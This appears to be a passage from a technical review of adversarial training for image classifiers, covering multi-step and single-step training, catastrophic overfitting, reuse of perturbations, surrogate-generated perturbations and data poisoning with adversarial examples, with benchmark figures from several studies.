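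Even without the extra epochs, surrogates could have saved at most a third of the compute here, because that is all the attack uses when it takes a single step and perturbs half of the images. In the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues, which takes seven attack steps on every image, the attack uses seven-eighths of the compute.

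## 2017–2026: Multi-step training on the model itself, and ways to cut its cost

### The case for training on the victim

Multi-step training still takes perturbations only from the model being trained, but it uses a stronger attack. A small kink in the loss near the training image can make a single gradient step ineffective, but it rarely stops an attack that recomputes the gradient several times. This makes the degenerate minimum much harder to reach.

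Mądry and colleagues based their argument on the min-max objective. If the inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation within the budget, the training loss is an upper bound on the loss under every attack within that budget, including attacks not yet invented. A low loss on a surrogate's perturbations gives no such bound, because other perturbations within the same budget may increase the victim's loss far more.

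PGD only estimates the worst perturbation, so Mądry and colleagues make a weaker claim about trained networks. They conjecture that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on the gradients of the loss.

### Danskin's theorem and a counterexample

Danskin's theorem lets the trainer update the weights as if the worst perturbation were fixed. Write $\varphi(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on one image. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ is worse than all others, the theorem gives

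$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The result is weaker when several perturbations tie for worst. If the weights move in a direction $h$, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

$$\varphi'(\theta, h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

where the maximum runs over all the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre et al. (2023) showed that this is wrong, with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. The step can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

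For example, suppose a model has two weights, and perturbations A and B both give a loss of 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (2, 1) under A and (−2, 1) under B. The attack happens to find A, and the trainer takes a step of 0.1 against its gradient, which changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss has increased. Lowering only the second weight by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

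Latorre et al. propose computing several adversarial examples for each image. Their method then looks for the weighted combination of the gradients that gives the steepest descent, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. In the example above, equal weights on A and B give the gradient (0, 1), which is the right direction. On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD still performed better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two standard components of image classifiers. Latorre et al. say current theory cannot explain why.

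Exact ties for the worst perturbation are probably rare, but the repeated PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues suggest that near-ties are common. A training step of ordinary size could then easily change which perturbation is worst.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a weak attack can also mislead the weight update if its solution is far below the true maximum, and that trainers generally stop the attack early anyway. The main argument for taking perturbations from the model being trained is therefore how well the resulting networks perform.

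### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks on CIFAR-10, a simple one and one with layers ten times as wide. They trained each in three ways and tested it with white-box attacks that used perturbations of up to 8/255. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
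| Simple, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Training on FGSM produced networks that classified FGSM images better than clean ones and failed completely under PGD. Training on seven-step PGD raised the wide network's white-box accuracy to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points. The simple network's clean accuracy fell by more than 13 points. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to capacity, because a boundary that keeps a whole region around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. On MNIST, their smallest networks predicted the same digit for every image after PGD training.

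PGD training also protected against transferred attacks, even though none of the training perturbations came from a surrogate. Mądry and colleagues tested the wide PGD-trained network on seven-step perturbations from six other networks, one for each row of the table and each with its own random initial weights. Its transfer accuracy averaged 80.3%. Perturbations from the networks with ordinary or FGSM training hardly lowered its accuracy, which stayed between 86.0% and 86.8%. Its lowest transfer accuracy was 64.2%, on perturbations from a second wide PGD-trained network. The wide FGSM-trained network's lowest transfer accuracy was 0.0%, also on perturbations from a network with the same architecture and training.

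The test was narrow, with only six surrogates from two closely related architectures. But it shows that a model can improve its transfer accuracy by training on its own perturbations if the attack is strong enough.

Testing has become stricter since 2017. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, which makes results easier to compare. A 2019 network that Carmon and co-workers trained with additional unlabelled images scores 59.53% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

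Pan and Yao (2026) note in *FastAT Benchmark* that the top leaderboard entries increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images and also differ in architecture and training schedule, so their rank is weak evidence of how well the training method itself works. Pan and Yao instead trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, for 100 epochs with each method and without extra data. With weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training, multi-step training on the model itself reached 82.4% clean accuracy and 50.5% under AutoAttack. Without averaging, clean accuracy was 85.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.3%.

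### What the attack steps cost

Training on a ten-step attack takes 11 passes per batch by the $K+1$ count, compared with one for ordinary training. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make 391 batches of up to 128, so an epoch takes 4,301 passes instead of 391.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, published timings that fit this count well. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card:

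| Attack steps in training | Minutes | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 93.2 | 22.3 |
| 3 | 785 | 90.0 | 41.4 |
| 5 | 1,140 | 85.2 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 2,027 | 87.5 | 47.1 |

Each additional step added about 177 minutes to training. Computing perturbations took 89% of the time in the ten-step run, close to the 91% expected from its share of the passes (10 of 11). Accuracy under attack rose by 19 points when going from one step to three, but by less than 6 more when going from three to ten.

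Ordinary training took 55 minutes, and the ten-step run took 37 times as long. The attack steps account for a factor of at most 11. The rest seems to come from longer training, since the weight updates alone took 214 minutes, almost four times as long as all of ordinary training.

### Reusing gradients within a batch

A backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the input together. Standard adversarial training wastes half of this. It uses only the input gradient in the attack steps and only the weight gradient in the update. The "free" method of Shafahi and co-workers uses both, and repeats each batch $m$ times:

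```
d = 0
for each batch x, y:
    repeat m times:
        run one forward-and-backward pass on x + d
        update the victim with the weight gradient
        d = clip(d + ε · sign(input gradient))
```

Each pass now updates both the model and the perturbation. With $m$ passes per batch, an epoch makes $m$ times as many weight updates, so a trainer can divide the number of epochs by $m$. Ten epochs with $m = 8$ take 80 passes per image, the same as 80 epochs of ordinary training.

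As a trade-off, the perturbations are always slightly out of date, because the input gradient is computed with the weights from before an update and the model trains on the resulting perturbation after that update. The model also trains on the same images several times in a row.

Studies disagree on whether the free method loses accuracy compared with multi-step training. Zheng and colleagues ran the free method with $m = 8$ for 640 minutes and measured 47.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly more than ten-step training had reached in 2,027 minutes. In Pan and Yao's tests, the free method took 1,979 seconds instead of 7,027, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.3%, 6 points less than that of multi-step training with weight averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it reached 13.5% compared with 19.8%. Pan and Yao's result deserves more weight because AutoAttack is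 the harder test and all their methods shared one training schedule.

### One step from a random start, and its sudden collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to single-step training in 2020. They moved each image to a random point within the perturbation budget, took one gradient step from there and clipped the result back to the budget. This takes two passes per batch. Tramèr and colleagues had already tried single-step training with a random start on MNIST, without success. The newer version could produce robust networks but was fragile.

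Training can proceed normally for many epochs and then fail within one. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises and may exceed clean accuracy. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It resembles the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described, except that the network was robust beforehand.

Clean accuracy often stays high when FGSM training fails, so it can't be relied on to detect the failure. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 batch by batch. Around batch 3,775, the input gradients before and after the attack step began to point in different directions. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until about 50 batches later.

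Teymourian and colleagues also tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes in the same direction. The network, trained at 8/255, still resisted steps of 6/255, but its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255. It had learned to classify images correctly at about the distance of its training perturbations, but not between there and the original images. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training perturbations that are always the same large size and vary too little in direction.

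Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes how the failure reinforces itself. When the boundary between classes becomes slightly distorted, the attack step sometimes produces an image with a lower loss than the clean one, which Lin calls an abnormal adversarial example. Training on these examples distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them. In Lin's experiment with a budget of 16/255, training with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch. Suppressing the abnormal examples prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that they help cause it.

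### Remedies and their price

Many of the remedies add more noise. N-FGSM, a 2022 method, draws the random start from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the final perturbation. Others add a penalty to the training loss. GradAlign penalises differences between the network's input gradients at neighbouring points, which keeps the loss surface close to linear, and AAER penalises abnormal adversarial examples. Still others choose a better starting point for the step. FGSM-PGI, for instance, starts from gradient information collected earlier in training.

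Pan and Yao compared more than twenty fast methods. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | 7,027 |
| FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7 | 43.1 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 | 1,941 |
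| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 5,612 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7 | 49.9 | 2,647 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 2,937 |

LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises outputs that change too much around an image. Both come within half a point of multi-step training in well under half the time. GradAlign saves little time here, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,573 for multi-step training.

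Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. The comparison with PGD, the multi-step baseline, depends on weight averaging. Every single-step method tested used averaging, and several beat PGD trained without it by more than 5 points. When PGD also used averaging, no single-step method beat it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET led by 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, less than the variation between runs. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent test would be useful.

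The averages don't show that some runs collapsed. Plain FGSM training reaches 37.3% in the table but scored 0.0% for Mądry and colleagues, probably because Pan and Yao kept the network from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which discards the epochs after a collapse. Even so, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy across runs was 5.3 points for FGSM with a random start and 25.3 points for ELLE, another penalty method.

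These reductions in computation mean that a trainer saves less by using a surrogate. Over 100 epochs, ten-step training on the victim takes 1,100 passes per image, ten times the 110 needed with fixed perturbations from an existing surrogate. Single-step training on the victim takes 200, less than twice as many as training with the surrogate's perturbations.

### The model's own past as a source

In 2018, Vivek and co-workers proposed training on perturbations from saved snapshots of the victim. A snapshot is fixed, like a surrogate, but it shares most of its training history with the victim, so its gradients should align with the victim's better than those of an unrelated model.

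The age of the snapshot probably matters. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved a ResNet-18 after every epoch of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and used each version to attack other networks. With a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), a multi-step attack with momentum reduced a separately trained ResNet-18 to 15.6% accuracy when computed on the fully trained version, and to 2.2% when computed on the most effective earlier version. For GoogLeNet, which has a different architecture, the figures were 26.6% and 5.6%.

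The most effective versions came from roughly epochs 20 to 40, while the networks reached their lowest validation loss between epochs 80 and 89. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the difference to smoother loss surfaces. Their explanation fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks from simpler surrogates transfer better. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet and disappeared for some pairs with MobileNetV2 as the surrogate.

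This suggests that a defender facing unknown attackers may get better training perturbations from a half-trained snapshot than from a recent one. However, Miller and Vosoughi used the snapshots only to attack, and did not test whether training on perturbations from them helps a model.

### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

A trainer can also keep the perturbations instead of the old models. Standard multi-step training restarts from the clean image in every epoch and discards the perturbation from the previous one. Zheng and colleagues asked how much of its strength that perturbation retains in the next epoch.

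One study took a model during adversarial training and tested how well perturbations transferred to it from six others: its own versions from the three preceding epochs, and three models trained with the same method but different random seeds. For each of the six, the study computed perturbed images and divided the errors and the loss they caused on the original model by those they caused on the model used to compute them. Both ratios were above 0.93 for the three earlier versions. They were lower for the independently trained models, even though these had the same architecture, data and training method.

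Small improvements can therefore accumulate over epochs. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch over ten epochs produced the same loss as a 12-step attack that started from scratch. On MNIST, one step per epoch over 40 epochs matched a 35-step attack.

The resulting method, ATTA, works as follows in its one-step version:

```
for each epoch:
    every 10 epochs, reset each d[x] to a small random value
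    for each image x, label y:
        d[x] = one attack step on the victim, starting from x + d[x]
        clip d[x] to the budget
        update(victim, x + d[x], y)
```

The perturbation still comes from the current victim's gradient, but most of the computation behind it took place in earlier epochs. The resets are necessary because the weights change quickly early in training, which makes the first perturbations useless later.

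Data augmentation causes another difficulty. Trainers usually crop and flip each image at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with the image in the next epoch. ATTA reverses the crop and flip before storing the perturbation on a padded copy of the image. With this reversal, one-step ATTA reached 51.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. It reached 42.6% when the stored perturbations did not line up, and 41.6% when Zheng and colleagues turned off augmentation.

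On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), Zheng and colleagues measured:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.5 | 47.1 | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.5 | 47.7 | 640 |
| ATTA, 1 step | 85.7 | 51.0 | 134 |
| ATTA, 3 steps | 85.4 | 52.6 | 267 |
| ATTA, 10 steps | 83.8 | 54.3 | 690 |

One-step ATTA trained 15 times as fast as ten-step PGD and was more accurate under attack. Carrying perturbations over explains only part of this speedup. Ten-step ATTA takes as many passes per batch as ten-step PGD but finished in about a third of the time, probably because Zheng and colleagues trained ATTA for only 40 epochs and ran the baselines with their original settings. A fairer comparison is between one-step and ten-step ATTA. The one-step version was 5.1 times as fast, compared with the factor of 5.5 expected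 from using 2 passes per batch instead of 11.

The gain in accuracy also depends on the baseline. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with TRADES, a training method that penalizes differences between the outputs for a clean image and its perturbed version. Ten-step PGD reached 56.6%. One-step ATTA reached 54.5% in a tenth of the time, and three-step ATTA reached 56.4% in less than a sixth. Against this stronger baseline, carried perturbations save a lot of time but add hardly any robustness. None of these figures were measured with AutoAttack, so they may be too high.

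On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, two-step ATTA reached 43.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD, about the same as the 43.4% of Shafahi and co-workers' free method with $m = 4$. ATTA's clean accuracy was 60.7%, almost 4 points lower than the free method's. ATTA took 97 hours to train on one graphics card, while the free method took about 50 hours on four cards of a different type.

FGSM-PGI also reuses information from earlier in training, but storing it for each image takes memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, it needed 18.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4.6 for multi-step training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.9% in Pan and Yao's comparison on CIFAR-10, close to the best single-step results.

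### SORA and the cost of tuning

Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA to keep single-step training from collapsing without storing perturbations or adding passes. The method adjusts the size of the attack step to the shape of the loss surface. Let $g$ be the input gradient at the random starting point, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the input gradient after the step. SORA computes

$$v = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\!\left(\alpha_{\max}, \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

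where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $g$. If the loss rises in a straight line, the gradient does not change, $v$ equals 1 and the step takes its maximum size. If the slope flattens along the way, $v$ falls and the step gets shorter, which makes it less likely to overshoot the peak.

Teymourian and colleagues set $\alpha_0$ to 0.02 and $\alpha_{\max}$ to twice the budget, or 16/255. When half of the slope remains after the step, $v$ is 0.5 and $\alpha^*$ is 0.04, about 10/255. When none remains, $\alpha^*$ is about 5/255. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and $\alpha^*$.

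SORA needs no extra passes because the backward pass for the weight update can also supply $g'$. This pass comes after the attack on the current batch, so SORA uses a running average of $v$ to set the step for the next batch.

SORA's advantage appears on datasets where other single-step methods fail. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, SORA reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while N-FGSM and AAER both reached 1.9% under the same attack. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack differed less, at 18.6% for SORA, 17.2% for AAER and 15.5% for N-FGSM, but SORA's clean accuracy was 8 to 9 points higher than theirs.

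On CIFAR-10, the adjustment did almost nothing, because the step stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches. On PathMNIST, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2% when Teymourian and colleagues removed the adjustment. Removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. This is weak support for their view that varied perturbations are crucial, although the random start still provided some variation.

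Teymourian and colleagues also argue that many fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning. They ran SORA with the same settings on six datasets and gave each competing method the best settings from earlier work. When they searched for better settings for the competitors, they found none that worked well on PathMNIST without performing significantly worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

Researchers may choose datasets that suit their own method, but Pan and Yao's results, which do not include SORA, support the same conclusion. NuAT had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any single-step method on CIFAR-10, at 50.1%. With the same training schedule, its accuracy was 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 26.9% and 19.8% for multi-step training with weight averaging.

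Tuning can easily cancel the compute saved by single-step training. A single-step run takes 2 passes per batch and a ten-step run takes 11, so doing six full single-step runs to find settings that work takes more compute than one ten-step run.

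## 2018–2026: What a model learns from perturbations fixed in advance

Fast single-step methods still need a new gradient from the model being trained to perturb each batch. Generating the perturbations from a surrogate and storing them before training avoids this extra computation. But because the stored perturbations don't change, the model may learn to resist them without becoming any harder to attack with new ones.

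### A linear example with three features

A linear classifier with three features multiplies them by weights $w$ and predicts +1 if the sum $w^\top x$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an input labeled +1, this sum is the margin by which the prediction is right. An attacker may shift each feature by up to ε = 0.1. A perturbation δ changes the margin by $w^\top\delta$, so the most damaging choice is $\delta = -\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$, which cuts the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$.

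Suppose the victim has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the surrogate has weights $v$ = (1, −1, −1). Training on the surrogate's perturbation then moves the victim's weights to (2, 1, 1).

| Victim's weights | Source of the perturbation | Perturbation | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 0.5) | Victim | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.35 |
| (2, −1, 0.5) | Surrogate | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.25 |
| (2, 1, 1) | Surrogate | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 |
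| (2, 1, 1) | Victim | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.40 |

After training, the surrogate's perturbation does no damage because its effects on the three features cancel out, but the worst-case damage to the victim has grown from 0.35 to 0.40. A trainer who recomputed the perturbation on the victim would have found this problem and trained on (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) next.

The general relation is

$$\varepsilon\, w^\top \operatorname{sign}(v) \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;-\; 2\varepsilon\sum_{i:\ \text{signs differ}} |w_i|$$

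The left side is the margin that the victim loses to the surrogate's perturbation, and the first term on the right is the margin it loses in the worst case. Training on the surrogate's perturbations favors a small left side. Shrinking the victim's weights relative to the margin achieves this and also improves the worst case. Moving weight onto features where the two models' weights differ in sign achieves it too, but may not improve the worst case. Accuracy on a surrogate's perturbations is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

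Adding surrogates helps less than one might hope. The worst case is a maximum over every possible pattern of signs,

$$\max_{s \in \{-1,1\}^d} \varepsilon\, w^\top s,$$

and each surrogate tests only its own pattern. A new surrogate with the signs (1, 1, −1) would cut the retrained victim's margin by 0.20. But a victim with weights (2, 0, 2) loses nothing to either surrogate and still loses 0.40 to its own worst perturbation. Three features have eight sign patterns, and $d$ features have $2^d$. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a number with 925 digits.

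The defender does not need all the patterns counted here, because one that differs from the victim's only on small weights does almost as much damage as the worst one. The victim also has to classify the training data correctly, which rules out many choices of weights. How much a few surrogates help therefore depends on how far real training moves the victim away from the surrogates' patterns.

### Cascade adversarial training

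Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, tried a stronger kind of surrogate. Ensemble adversarial training had used single-step perturbations from ordinary networks. Na and colleagues found that multi-step perturbations transferred best between networks trained the same way. On CIFAR-10, multi-step perturbations of up to 16 (on the 0–255 scale) from an ordinary 20-layer ResNet reduced another ordinary one to 2.7% accuracy, but a network with single-step adversarial training only to 55.8%. When the surrogate had also had adversarial training, the ordinary network's accuracy was 60.1% and the adversarially trained network's was 28.5%.

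They therefore trained a defended network first and computed multi-step perturbations on it for the CIFAR-10 training images, with budgets from 1 to 16. They then trained a new 110-layer ResNet from scratch on these perturbations and on single-step perturbations from the new network itself. In each batch of 128 images, 64 were perturbed. Both networks started from the same initial weights because perturbations from deep networks with different initial weights were less similar.

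In some runs, a penalty pulled the network's internal representation of a perturbed image towards that of the clean image. The table compares the training methods with and without this penalty. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and Na and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under 20-step attacks transferred from seven other networks.

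| Training | Clean (%) | White-box, 5 steps, 4/255 (%) | Carlini–Wagner, 4/255 (images resisted of 100) | Worst transferred attack, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 92.3 | 9.2 | 4 | 27.9 |
| Ensemble | 92.3 | 21.1 | 6 | 54.7 |
| Cascade | 92.3 | 33.4 | 5 | 56.4 |
| Victim only, with penalty | 92.3 | 20.9 | 7 | 39.6 |
| Ensemble, with penalty | 91.3 | 38.3 | 16 | 67.7 |
| Cascade, with penalty | 91.5 | 42.5 | 15 | 63.9 |

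Without the penalty, cascade training doubled the worst transfer accuracy and more than tripled accuracy under the five-step white-box attack, but the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 5 images instead of 4. As the linear example would predict, the gains were real against transferred attacks and almost absent in the worst case. The penalty improved white-box robustness with all three training methods. It raised the number of images on which the Carlini–Wagner attack failed by only 3 when all the perturbations came from the victim, but by 10 when some came from other networks.

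The cascade network was trained with a defended surrogate, and its transfer accuracy was lowest against perturbations from an ordinary network. Na and colleagues suggest using several surrogates, both ordinary and defended, to close this gap.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and broke seven fully or partly. They could not push the accuracy of cascade training, one of the other two, below what Na and colleagues had claimed, but the claimed accuracy was low. Athalye and colleagues list white-box accuracy of 15% at a budget of 0.015, about 4/255 (their discussion gives 16%), compared with over 70% for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues at the same budget. The 15% agrees with Na and colleagues' own count on 100 images.

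The two networks differed in architecture as well as training, so the source of the perturbations may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is very large, and PubDef, a later defence trained against public models, shows a similar one: it resists transferred attacks much better than white-box attacks.

### Passing on robustness through a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset can nevertheless produce white-box robustness if it changes which features are worth learning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker has done their worst:

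$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The minimum runs over the perturbations within the budget. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. It helps on clean images, but an attacker can reverse it. Ordinary training uses both kinds because only a feature's ability to predict the label matters.

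Ilyas and colleagues wanted a training set in which only robust features predicted the label. They started with an adversarially trained model and let $g(x)$ be the activations in its last hidden layer, which represent the features it uses. For each training image $x$ they picked another image $x_0$ at random and changed it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

They stored the result, $x_r$, with the label of $x$. The features that the robust model uses are then the same in $x_r$ as in $x$. The other features should stay roughly as they were in the random image, so on average they don't help predict the label.

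Ordinary training on these images, without attacks, gave a new network good clean accuracy and good white-box accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, though the network did not fully match the adversarially trained model. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset from a model with ordinary training. Ordinary training on it also gave good clean accuracy, but almost no white-box robustness. New networks with a different architecture from the source model showed the same pattern, so the datasets did not simply encode one network's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also reports nontrivial clean and robust accuracy from ordinary training on the robust dataset.

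The linear example helps explain how this works. If the last two features no longer predict the label, giving them weight doesn't lower the loss in ordinary training. The victim might end up with weights (2, 0, 0) instead of (2, 1, 1), and its worst-case loss of margin would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. The victim becomes robust because it has fewer nonzero weights for an attacker to exploit, whatever their signs.

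This method differs from training on stored perturbations in two ways. It rebuilds the stored images from unrelated photographs, so they can lie far outside the perturbation budget around $x$. It also needs a surrogate that is already robust. Ilyas and colleagues trained theirs adversarially on its own perturbations, so the method moves that computation to an earlier stage. A defender training several victims could do it just once.

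### What the perturbations contain

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether small perturbations from an ordinary model contain useful information on their own. They perturbed each training image until the model assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", for example, even though a person would see nothing in it to support that label.

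A network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. The figure was 43.7% when a fixed rule gave every image of one class the same wrong label. The second result is more surprising because everything a person can see in those training images consistently points to the wrong answer. The perturbations must have contained features that also occur in real images of the assigned class.

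This may explain transfer: models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features affects all the models. In a test with five architectures, those that learned more from a ResNet-50's relabelled images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from a ResNet-50. By the same logic, training a victim on a surrogate's perturbations can stop it from relying on features that the two models share.

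Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls them "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots of one set of weights without using any features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such examples exist. They cite perturbations that another researcher had designed not to transfer, and a network could not learn to classify from them. Training on a surrogate's perturbations is unlikely to teach a model about bugs that the surrogate does not share.

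### What happens when perturbed images replace the clean ones

If a perturbation adds features of another class to an image that keeps its original label, a model trained on that image learns to associate those features with the original label. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used this effect in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They wanted to release images that people could view but nobody could use to train a classifier, for example to stop others from training face-recognition models on social media photographs.

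They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and froze it. They then perturbed every training image with 250 steps of PGD against this network at 8/255, kept the correct labels, and trained new networks from scratch on the perturbed images alone. This is the simple training loop for a surrogate's stored perturbations, with a strong attack.

| Training images | Clean accuracy of a new ResNet-18 (%) |
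|---|---|
| Original | 94.56 |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.52 |
| Surrogate's perturbations, 4/255 | 40.14 |
| Surrogate's perturbations, 8/255 | 6.25 |

Random guessing would give 10%. Four other architectures ended up between 6% and 11%, so the effect did not depend on the victim resembling the surrogate. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63%, or to 1.45% when the attack moved all images of a class towards the same wrong class.

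The new networks easily fit their training data. The ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images but only 6.16% of the clean versions, so unaltered images were themselves adversarial examples for this network.

The new network's errors closely followed the surrogate's perturbations. If the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", the new network learned to associate cat features with the label "dog", and later labelled clean cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the perturbed images with the classes that the surrogate assigned to them, clean accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. This agrees with the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and is strong evidence that the images still contained useful information, but about the wrong classes.

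The linear example has the same weakness. The surrogate's perturbation moves every input with the label +1 by (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and every input with the label −1 by the opposite amount, so the perturbation reveals the label. It increases the margin of a victim with weights (1, 2, 2) by 0.3. During training, this victim therefore correctly classifies an input that it would misclassify by 0.2 without the perturbation.

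### Why clean images have to stay in the mix

Fowl and colleagues also mixed clean and perturbed images in different proportions. For comparison, they trained networks on the clean part alone.

| Share of clean images | Clean part alone (%) | Clean and perturbed together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 92.2 |
| 80% | 93.9 | 93.7 |

Keeping a tenth of the images clean raised accuracy from 6.25% to 85.3%. Clean images probably help because a network that treats cat features as evidence for "dog" misclassifies every clean cat in the training set, so it has to find a rule that also works without the perturbation. Ensemble and cascade training leave half of each batch clean, which protects them from this failure.

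In the table, the perturbed images changed clean accuracy little, apart from a gain of 3 points at the smallest share. Fowl and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so the comparison does not show whether the images made the network more robust.

Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images and still reached clean accuracy of 79% to 87%, because their perturbations came from the current version of the model being trained. If that model began to treat cat features as evidence for "dog", the next attack would remove those features from the dog images, and the shortcut would stop working. According to Fowl and colleagues, this kind of adversarial training pushes the model to classify the whole region around each image correctly, while fixed perturbations require it to fit only one point in that region.

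They confirmed this by running adversarial training on the poisoned dataset, which added perturbations from the victim to the stored ones. Clean accuracy rose to 83.01%. Each clean image lies within 8/255 of its poisoned version, so a network that is robust across that distance should also classify the clean image correctly. The result is within the 82% to 85% range that Pan and Yao measured for the same architecture after multi-step training on clean data, so the poison seems to have reduced accuracy very little.

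### A static surrogate with frozen features

Fixed perturbations are most attractive when compute is scarce. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022) studied such a case in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*. They started with a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) that had been trained with DINO, a method that doesn't need labels. They froze this network and trained only a classification head on its output, using 93,600 training images, to sort ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

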